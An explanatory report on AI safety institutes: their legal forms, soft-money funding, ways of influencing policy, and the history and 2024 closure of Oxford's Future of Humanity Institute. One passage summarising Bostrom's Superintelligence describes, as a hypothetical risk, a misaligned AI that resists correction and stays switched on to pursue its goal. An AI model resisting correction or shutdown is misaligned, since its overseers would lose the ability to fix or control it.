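# Academic and independent AI safety institutes: how they are organised, how they influence policy and industry, and why some close

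## What these institutes are and how they are organised

AI safety institutes study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Some do technical research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Others work on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company policies that steer how people build and use AI. Many founders came to the subject through existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since 2023 several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which causes some confusion over the name. The best known is Britain's, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Academic and independent institutes answer to a university or a charity's board rather than to a government minister.

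Around 2000, only a handful of people worked on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, was founded that year, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In 2016 Berkeley opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Cambridge added the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, built their own safety teams. Governments were the last to set up AI safety bodies, doing so after ChatGPT had led cabinets to discuss AI.

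By one count from September 2025, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from roughly 400 in 2022. The compiler searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The count covered 70 technical organisations and 45 in policy, governance and advocacy, with some on both lists. The figure is rough. A researcher at the Berkeley centre said he would have counted 18 people there, not 10, and a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there belonged. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The count also largely omits Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. The field would still be small after any plausible correction. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic,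 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of people in safety roles at the AI companies and thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

### The movement and the main funder

Much of the field's money, and many of its staff, come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape around a group of Oxford philosophers in about 2010. Its early members mostly focused on global poverty and compared charities by how much good a given sum would do. Some of them applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if a catastrophe could end humanity's future and very few people are working to prevent it, one more researcher may make a large difference. That conclusion depends on a guess about the size of the risk and on the belief that research can reduce it, and someone who accepts the argument about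 poverty can still reject either.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all its causes. Its staff compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and what additional money could achieve.

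They also write that from 2015 they "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety. This overstates their role, since the institutes in Oxford and California had already been working for ten and fifteen years respectively, though with far less money. The organisation's influence today is harder to dispute. An April 2026 review of the field estimated that it probably provides well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and critics have objected to the field relying so heavily on one donor.

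### Four organisational forms

An institute's legal form settles who employs its researchers, who holds its money and who can close it.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who holds the money | Who can end the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre inside one department | The university, through the host faculty | The host faculty | The host faculty |
| University-wide institute | The university, through a school or central body | The university, in the institute's accounts | The university or the school above the institute |
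| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor's board |
| Independent non-profit | The non-profit | The non-profit | Its own board |

A centre inside one university department gets the university's name, students and academic standing without having to build its own administration. In exchange, the host faculty approves its hires and can end the centre without formally closing it, by letting contracts lapse. Oxford's philosophy faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024.

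A university-wide institute does not belong to any single discipline. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity houses three research centres, including the existential risk and Leverhulme centres, and runs master's and doctoral programmes. Teaching probably helps such an institute last, because it gives the university its own reason to keep it. These arrangements can overlap. The Oxford Martin School, which works across Oxford's faculties, paid for much of the Future of Humanity Institute's early work while the philosophy faculty housed the institute.

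Outside the universities, a new group often starts under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that legally holds the money and employs the staff of a project that is not yet a legal body of its own. Two versions are common in the United States. In the comprehensive version, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor, which employs its staff and keeps final authority over operations (Northeastern University School of Law, *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships*, 2025). In the other version, according to NNFS, the American network of fiscal sponsors, the project stays a separate entity and handles its own tax reporting and liabilities. AI safety groups tend to use the comprehensive version because it suits projects with staff. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, for example, a sponsored project legally becomes Ashgro's, and Ashgro hires the project's leader. Convergence Analysis, a charity that also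 runs its own research, offers a similar service, described in its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*.

Founders choose fiscal sponsorship because it lets them accept grants and sign employment contracts without first spending months registering a charity. Sponsors commonly charge 6 to 10 per cent of a project's income, sometimes more. They tend to be cautious about hiring, travel and contracts, because a lawsuit against one project can damage all the others they sponsor.

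A sponsored project can run itself day to day while its sponsor holds legal authority over it. After leaving Oxford, GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was first sponsored by Effective Ventures, a British organisation. GovAI's director set its course and approved most consequential decisions, but Effective Ventures' trustees held legal authority over it until it could become a charity with its own trustees. A host's problems also affect its projects. The organisation that administered the AI Safety Fund, which provides grants for independent research, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, then took over the fund's management, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

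An independent non-profit's board appoints its director, the organisation receives grants directly, and no faculty or sponsor can overrule its hires. But it must run its own payroll, audits and tax filings, and it has no parent body to support it in a bad year. Funders cannot legally close it, but a funder that supplies most of its income can come close to doing so by not renewing a grant.

### Soft money, and why a rich centre may be unable to hire

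Universities pay their permanent lecturers from recurring income, such as tuition fees, state funding and endowments. Safety institutes rely almost entirely on time-limited grants and gifts, known as soft money. A three-year grant pays for a three-year post, so researchers work on fixed-term contracts and start looking for their next job well before the current one ends.

Some directors prefer short contracts. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) explains that contracts of two or three years let the Oxford institute take chances on unusual people, because it was nearly impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford. He guesses that about 30 per cent of those hired were offered a chance to stay on. He also concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than large sums.

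The host university also takes a share of grant money to cover overheads, which are costs not tied to any single project, such as buildings, payroll, insurance and legal advice. It does this by adding a percentage to each grant's direct costs. Some donors cap that percentage or refuse to pay it. The department then has to do the administrative work for each new post at its own expense, so it can see a large gift as a burden.

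A centre can have millions in funding and still be unable to hire, because the money sits in the department's account. To hire a researcher, the department has to approve the post, convene a panel, issue a contract and perhaps sponsor a visa, and it remains the employer when the grant runs out. If its administrators have no time, or its professors have lost patience, no one is hired. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted the Oxford institute £13.3 million, and the donation behind that grant was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. Sandberg reports that much of the grant remained unspent, and he blames the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the freezes that followed. He was a member of the institute and says his account is neither unbiased nor complete, so the faculty might well explain the same facts differently.

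Academic discipline is another obstacle to hiring. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to arrange a senior appointment for someone whose main field was not philosophy, which is a problem for an institute that needs computer scientists.

One remedy is for an outside charity to employ the staff. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that supplies university researchers with staff and services. Such a charity can lend a centre an engineer or an events manager, but it cannot appoint a lecturer. BERI (2017) asked for $403,890 to support its core team and to hire staff for a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy said it backed the idea because its impression was that universities often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. It later gave BERI $70,000 to take on more university groups in 2024, for services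 "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

### Five routes of influence

Institutes of every form claim to have changed what governments and companies do. They usually point to one of five things, listed here from the hardest for an outsider to check to the easiest: officials cited their work, officials asked for their advice, officials let them draft rules, a company let them test its products, or their people took up posts in government or industry. This order does not rank the size of the effect, since a widely read book could have more influence than a dozen appointments and be harder to trace.

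A citation shows that someone found a text useful, though perhaps for a purpose its author did not intend. Two researchers on an Oxford programme connected with the Future of Humanity Institute estimated that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation, a figure Sandberg calls widely cited and misunderstood. A British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the institute's Toby Ord, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. The book had evidently reached the prime minister's office, but the quotation does not show whether it changed any decision there.

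Advice is stronger evidence of influence, because an official had to ask for it. Sandberg names eight people from the institute whom the British parliament invited to present, and Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General. Such invitations prove access, but a committee hears many witnesses and can ignore all of them.

When a researcher drafts part of a law, a technical standard, a code of practice or a company's safety framework, anyone can trace the contribution by comparing the drafts with the final text. A safety framework is a published policy stating which safeguards the company will apply at which model capabilities. Contributions to official reports can also be traced, but the reports have less force. For example, Ord and Nick Beckstead wrote a signed chapter on existential risk from new technologies for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.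 The chapter did not bind anyone to act.

When an institute tests a model, its staff get access to it, try to find out whether it can do something dangerous, and report the results, ideally before release. The institute and the company can each publish an account of the test, so readers can check one against the other. The company normally decides how much access to give and what to do about the findings. A test that delays or changes a release is much better evidence of influence than one that is only mentioned in an appendix.

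When an institute's researcher takes a post in government or at a company, the name and date are usually on public record. The move may be permanent or a secondment, a temporary posting from which the researcher returns. Several junior researchers from the Oxford institute went on secondment to advise on technology policy, and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, went on to lead long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. These people could influence decisions from the inside, but it is much harder to learn what they did there, because most of the work is confidential and was done for their new employer.

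### The counterfactual test

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without an institute. Nobody can observe the latter, and there is no control group for policy. Several organisations usually press for the same measure at once. Sandberg concedes that on many topics the Oxford institute was not the only early actor, and that many of its outside associates did most of the work of building up a field. Officials also tend to invite advisers whose views they already like, so those preferences may explain both the advice and the decision. The release of ChatGPT would also have pushed AI up the agenda of most governments from late 2022 even if no institute had published anything.

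Institutes report their successes to funders, and funders report to other donors, so both also have an interest in appearing successful. Coefficient Giving is fairly open about how hard impact is to measure. For goals such as making a bioterrorism catastrophe less likely, its staff find formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and rely more on qualitative comparison.

Some evidence narrows the uncertainty. A researcher's name on an official text shows that they took part, but not whether someone else would have written much the same thing. Stronger evidence is an institute's wording appearing in a rule, especially when the wording is unusual, the institute published it first and earlier official drafts lacked it. Decision-makers can say directly whether an institute changed their decision, but ministers and executives also thank outside experts out of courtesy.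 Their testimony is most convincing when they have no tie to the institute, name a particular decision and explain what they would otherwise have done.

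## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2020

The Future of Humanity Institute started in 2005 as a three-year project with enough money for a handful of people. The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, who gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future, made his case to the university's development office, and became the institute's director. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, recounts an institute legend that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, though the details are now hazy.

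Martin funded the institute through the Oxford Martin School, which supplied about 60 per cent of its income up to 2016. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors each supplied about 20 per cent. For the first few years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers.

### No teaching, few meetings, short contracts

Bostrom tried to keep ordinary academic duties away from his researchers. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. Sandberg remembers very few planning meetings; people mostly met to discuss ideas, often informally. Bostrom guarded his own time too. Tanya Singh, who held senior operations jobs there for five years and was sometimes his assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times.

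Operations staff overworked to make this freedom possible. Singh sometimes worked 22 hours a day to keep the institute running. In a forum discussion of Sandberg's report, her former colleague Carrick Flynn confirmed these hours and wrote that such sacrifices had damaged the health and family lives of operations staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another former administrator, complained that the institute praised people for working absurdly long hours instead of fixing the cause.

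The short contracts also affected who applied. Sandberg thinks they attracted people who loved the work and put off careerists. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in the same discussion that they also put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never leave a permanent post for a temporary one. Chappell is probably right, and the institute may have missed out on useful criticism as well as a few hires, because experienced outsiders are often the people most willing to tell a young group that it is wrong.

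Bostrom wanted to hire people from many disciplines who could work without an agreed method. But philosophy faculty members sat on the appointment panels, and candidates had to make sense to them. Sandberg got his job after explaining some neuroscience to the panel and mentioning that he could design websites. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, joined in 2011, and Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey arrived in 2011 and 2012 to do technical AI safety research. From 2018 a Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to explore, and a scholarship scheme supported Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, most of them not philosophers, and was larger than the faculty that housed it. The faculty froze the institute's hiring in 2020.

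### From neglected topic to new field

Sandberg describes a cycle he considers typical of the institute. Researchers picked an important topic that almost nobody studied and worked on it in what he calls a greenhouse, sheltered from academic fashion. They tried to show that progress was possible, set out research directions and attracted able people. Once the field could survive without them, they moved on to something else.

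The ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's abilities, went through this cycle first. After several years of papers and workshops, the staff concluded around 2010 that AI and catastrophic risks would matter more, and most of them stopped working on enhancement. AI governance followed in 2017, when Allan Dafoe set up a programme on it. The programme became the institute's largest team and later left the university. A 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software, led to a technical roadmap in 2008, but the field has stayed small.

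Early on, the institute's researchers often worked on whatever a grant would pay for. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and Sandberg concedes they may have written a fair number to satisfy funders. For Amlin, they studied whether insurers who relied on the same catastrophe models might all make the same mistake at once. It was a good question, but Sandberg admits it was not a natural fit. The institute was not free to choose its subjects until the large Open Philanthropy grants of 2017 and 2018.

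The staff were unusually good at naming problems. One example is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described in 2016. If ten well-meaning laboratories can each publish a dangerous result, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Adding equally careful laboratories raises the risk, because a single mistake is enough. The remedy is for the laboratories to agree on a common rule or decide together.

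The Future of Humanity Institute's closing page lists existential risk, AI alignment and AI governance among the ideas it helped originate. The claim is strongest for existential risk, where Bostrom's early papers came before almost all other work on the subject. It is weaker for alignment, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already studying in California.

### *Superintelligence* and the technology leaders

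In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, but the chapter on AI soon outgrew the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference the institute held in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. The book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014 and became a bestseller.

Much of the argument rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with many different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Together, they imply that a machine much more capable than people, with a goal its designers got slightly wrong, would have reasons to resist correction and take things people need, even if it did not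 hate anyone.

The argument works best if advanced AI takes the form of a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler, who also worked at the institute, disputed this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies would more naturally build many specialised AI services, which together could do what a superintelligence does without forming one agent with one aim. Companies have since built both chatbots that answer one request at a time and agents that pursue a task for hours, so neither man's view has fully prevailed.

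Technology leaders soon praised the book publicly. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Elon Musk*. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. During a discussion with the head of the Chinese company Baidu, Bill Gates said he would "highly recommend" it, according to a note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. He recommended it again at the 2016 Code Conference, along with a book on machine learning by Pedro Domingos, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the 2 books we should all read to understand AI* (2016).

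These endorsements are good evidence that Bostrom's book reached powerful people, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they did. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and when Musk explained the founding in court in 2026, he pointed to Google. According to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, he testified that the idea took shape after an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) adds that he wanted a "counterpoint" to a company with all the money, computers and talent, and that his concerns about AI went back a long time. The book may have strengthened concerns he already had.

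If *Superintelligence* helped persuade Musk and other rich people to compete in building AI, it may also have worked against Bostrom's aims by speeding up development of the technology it warned about. The judge in the case remarked that Musk had gone on to build his own AI company despite the risks he described.

Sandberg says that the institute's funding rose substantially after the book's success. Musk became a donor, and in 2015 the institute's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in its first round of AI safety grants.

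### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

Bostrom worried mostly about machines escaping human control. In 2017 the institute held a workshop on a more familiar danger, people using AI to do harm, and the participants published their report in February 2018. Miles Brundage, then at the institute, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's existential risk centre led 26 authors from 14 organisations, including OpenAI, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

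*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covered attacks on computers, such as fraudulent emails that software tailors to each victim; attacks on people and property, for example with drones; and attacks on politics, through surveillance and faked video. It argued that AI could make existing attacks cheaper and some new ones possible. It recommended that policymakers work more closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse before publishing. In some cases that might mean withholding part of a result, which went against the field's habit of openness.

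Sandberg calls the report influential, but he was a colleague of several of its authors. The best outside evidence comes from OpenAI. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concern about malicious applications, and released it in stages over the following months. The report had recommended something close to this. Two of the report's authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, already worked at OpenAI when it appeared, and Brundage joined later in 2018.

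This is a stronger case than the praise for *Superintelligence* because the substance and timing match, but it still does not isolate what the institute contributed. OpenAI's staff helped write the report, so they may have brought their concerns to Oxford rather than formed them there. The workshop probably gave people who already shared a worry a common text and some practical proposals.

### Asking the experts when

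The institute's researchers also surveyed people working on AI about when it might match human abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at the 2011 conference, a small group who had chosen to attend an event about machine intelligence. Vincent Müller and Bostrom later surveyed several larger groups. The best-known survey, by Katja Grace, Owain Evans and colleagues, largely avoided the problem of asking only enthusiasts by contacting researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. It received 352 replies.

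Respondents collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. When the team asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the answer was about 120 years. The two questions describe almost the same event, since a machine that can do every task can surely do every job. The 75-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording.

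Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 through AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI. The 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents. The date by which they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The equivalent date for all occupations was still much later, at 2116, so the odd gap between the two forecasts remained. Researchers gave these answers before most of today's models existed, so they are not a reliable guide to the field's current view.

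The surveys are widely cited, and Sandberg says that surveying experts is now common practice. Citations are fairly good evidence of a survey's influence, because surveys are meant to be quoted. But Grace ran the later rounds herself, so they show that the series lasted, not that outsiders adopted it. Sandberg finds little consensus among experts and good reason to doubt their forecasts, but thinks their attitudes are still worth knowing. The surveys have probably changed the debate most through another question, about extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, which made it hard to dismiss the worry as one that only philosophers held.

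### Contact with governments

Bostrom spoke at the United Nations on 7 October 2015 about the security problems that AI and other new technologies might create. Sandberg says Bostrom was invited to address the General Assembly, while Ough describes a briefing to a committee. Ough's version is probably more accurate, since national leaders and diplomats give most speeches to the full Assembly.

Other contacts were about biology as much as AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie represented the institute at the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva in December 2017. Earlier that year, researchers linked to the institute published a report on existential risk and diplomacy that grew out of a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry. In 2020 the institute's researchers set up a COVID-19 forecasting project and gave analysis to officials from several governments.

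Sandberg does not date the eight invitations to the British parliament, which went to Bostrom, Dafoe and Toby Ord among others, so most are hard to connect with any decision. The two that can be dated went to Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, who gave evidence on AI to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2023. ChatGPT had been released two months earlier, and MPs had their own reasons to ask about AI.

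Boris Johnson's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2021 is the most famous case. He compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and quoted Ord's remark that we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble. Johnson used the image to argue for action on climate change, a cause he already supported, before the Glasgow summit. In the book the image comes from, Ord ranks AI as a much larger existential risk than climate change.

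Ord and several colleagues also helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. Sandberg notes that the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. He also says that the pandemic had made officials far more aware of global risks. The pandemic was the main reason officials were persuaded, though the institute's earlier work meant that it had something ready when they wanted advice.

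### Researchers who left

Jan Leike worked at the institute before joining DeepMind, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback with researchers at OpenAI. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. The technique became standard for chatbots. Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic by November 2024, when Ough wrote. The institute deserves credit for hiring him early, but he did this work elsewhere.

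Brundage, who had proposed rules for AI companies before joining OpenAI, stayed there for six years, advising on policy and on the company's readiness for more powerful systems. He left in October 2024, and in January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that argues for independent audits of AI companies.

Evans stayed longer, and while still at Oxford he helped create TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. According to Ough, major developers were still using it in 2024. He now leads Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. Grace has continued to lead AI Impacts, which Ough counts among the projects that grew out of the institute's work.

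Through these careers, people with the institute's concerns moved into companies and new non-profits. But all four were already interested in the future of AI when the institute took them on, and would quite possibly have ended up somewhere similar without it. The institute offered them a salary and colleagues who took the subject seriously, when there were few other employers in the field.

### Longtermism and its critics

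Many of the institute's staff were longtermists, who thought that protecting the long-run future should be a central moral priority. Bostrom had given a version of the argument for this view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Suppose that civilisation could flourish for a billion years, each worth about the same. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then gain 1 per cent of that future's value, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. So someone who wants to maximise total well-being should care far more about reducing extinction risk than about reaching that future sooner.

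The arithmetic works only if we count the happiness of people who may never exist, and many philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss to anyone. In *The Precipice*, Ord replies that there are other reasons to prevent extinction, including duties to people alive today and to the earlier generations who built what we have.

Another difficulty for longtermism is that a large enough prize can outweigh any doubt. Bostrom made this point himself in 2009 with a story he called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However unlikely the promise, the stranger can always raise the offer. If longtermism leads people to spend money on absurdly small chances, something is wrong with the reasoning. Ord replies that the chances are not small. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century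 at one in ten, though this is his personal judgement and is not based on statistics.

If he is even roughly right, the case for AI safety does not need longtermism. A risk of one in ten, or even one in a hundred, threatens people alive now, and ordinary concern for them would justify a good deal of research. The distant future matters more for harder choices, such as whether a donor should spend the next million on AI or on malaria.

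Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, is more hostile, arguing that if the future is worth almost infinitely more than the present, present suffering looks trivial and people may excuse terrible acts in the future's name. Torres also links longtermism to eugenics, citing a 1996 email in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and his January 2023 apology for it. Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it, and after an investigation the university told him that it did not consider him a racist. These criticisms do not settle whether longtermism is true, since a bad motive can lie behind a sound argument, but they gave outsiders a reason to ask whose idea of a good future the institute had in mind.

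The institute's philosophers had a partial answer to the worry that longtermism could justify terrible acts. Bostrom proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. Longtermism would get some seats, theories that forbid harming innocent people would get others, and the delegates could bargain. This offers protection as long as the person assigning the seats does not give nearly all of them to one theory.

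A similar problem affected the institute as a whole. Its staff read the same blogs, shared many of the same friends and mostly agreed about what mattered. In personal reflections after the closure, Sandberg wrote that if the institute had failed intellectually, it was probably by developing a shared model of the world and the future that needed "more constant challenge". He hoped for more such organisations that did not think alike, and named Cambridge's existential risk centre as one. Staff could contradict the director and still publish under the institute's name, as Drexler did. But Drexler also believed that superintelligence was coming and mattered enormously, and the institute's staff had less practice arguing with people who doubted both.

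## Why two Oxford institutes closed, and what followed

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, a younger Oxford centre with overlapping interests, closed at the end of July 2025. Former members of the Future of Humanity Institute have written and talked at length about why it closed, while the university gave the press a three-sentence statement. Nobody seems to have publicly explained why the Global Priorities Institute closed.

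### From the largest grant to the last day

The Future of Humanity Institute's decline began when it had the most money. According to Sandberg's figures, the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave it a little over £4 million in its first decade, up to 2016. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second grant being about three times the earlier supporters' total. The philosophy faculty could not process new posts fast enough to keep up with the funding, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent.

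A new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. Several members of the institute told Ough that relations then got worse. Timpson chose not to comment, so only their account is public. In 2019 some of the staff brainstormed existential risks to the institute itself, typing suggestions into a shared document and voting on them. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, reports that many suggested trouble with the university's administration, and that some specifically named a hiring freeze.

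The freeze began in 2020 and covered fundraising as well as hiring. The faculty occasionally allowed exceptions after negotiation, but the Research Scholars Programme could not take new scholars. Because the researchers were on short contracts, a freeze could empty the institute within about three years without the university dismissing anyone. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

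Staff tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give the institute more autonomy. By the staff's own account, this was poorly received.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to colleagues and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but set the institute back administratively by about a year. GovAI left the university in 2021.

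The institute also moved in 2021, to Trajan House on the outskirts of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. The move put the staff closer to their intellectual allies but probably didn't improve their standing among the philosophers. Tanya Singh, whose extreme working hours had kept the administration going, left in June 2022. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours.

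That summer Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give large sums to longtermist projects. He was based in the Bahamas, and many people from Trajan House flew there. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed late in 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for his racist email of 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. When staff asked the university about their future, they were told it was a matter for the director, although they were not allowed to consult him. The suspension lasted until August, when the university cleared him.

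A company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative was registered in the same month, as a commenter pointed out in the forum discussion of Sandberg's report. By the time the institute closed, Bostrom's website listed him as the company's principal researcher. He or his colleagues were evidently preparing to work outside Oxford before the faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

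Some staff heard about the closure by accident. In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, at his desk in Trajan House to tell him that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was writing in an Alpine chalet when he heard. He told Ough that the news was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

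### Paperwork and hostility

Many former members blame the faculty. Their favourite example is a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Staff jokingly adopted the "Oxford" as a unit of work equal to 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, who handled the grant, confirmed the number in the forum discussion. At three minutes an email, the task would have taken him about two working days. Sandberg describes the final years as a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy, and Flynn wrote that Oxford had killed the institute.

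Somebody must have decided on the freeze, so slow administration can't explain it, though it can explain much of the frustration. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freeze and other measures were meant to throttle the institute's work. Richard Chappell, the philosopher who had criticised the institute's short contracts, thought a freeze on fundraising sounded extremely unusual and hoped to learn the reasons for it.

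A less hostile explanation also fits the events of 2020. The office may have stopped accepting appointments because it could not keep up with them. The institute had not yet spent its last donation, so new ones would have added to the backlog.

The later events are harder to explain this way. Senior staff talked to the physics faculty about a transfer and discussed joining an Oxford college or leaving the university. Any of these moves would have relieved the philosophers of the work. Staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer to physics, but they have published no proof. They were also reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued its name, so remaining under the philosophy faculty was partly their own choice. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

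Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, promising big-picture thinking about a future with AI. Ough assumes that the university designed it as a replacement, with new staff and more classical philosophy. Even if he is wrong, the new lab makes it less likely that the faculty's only objection to the institute was the workload, though a small lab may need much less administration than an institute of 40.

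### The director's part in it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who spent four years dealing with the faculty on the institute's behalf, gives a different account. In the forum discussion, he predicted that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship would prove to be the biggest contributor to the closure. He wrote that both sides had a part in the breakdown, and that the institute could still have repaired the relationship while he was there. He thought he had partly repaired it himself, at least for a time, with both the philosophy faculty and the Oxford Martin School.

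He left to help set up Cambridge's existential risk centre, so his direct experience comes from well before the freeze, when the institute was much smaller. This limits his account, but if relations were already poor then, neither the chair who arrived in 2018 nor the large grants can be the whole explanation.

Many of the institute's offences were minor. Staff used Gmail when the university wanted them to use Outlook, and they travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bill. These breaches mattered to the university, even if they look trivial to someone working on human extinction, because it was the legal employer. Its administrators would have had to deal with the consequences if a researcher lost confidential data or had an accident abroad. An institute that wanted the freedom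 to study strange subjects had good reason to cooperate on routine administration.

Sandberg largely accepts this criticism, even though he stayed to the end and resented the faculty's rules. He writes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship, and made serious missteps because staff misjudged how other parts of the university would take their messages. He also says it failed to replace its informal early habits with a proper structure as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than his complaints about the faculty, because he had no reason to invent them.

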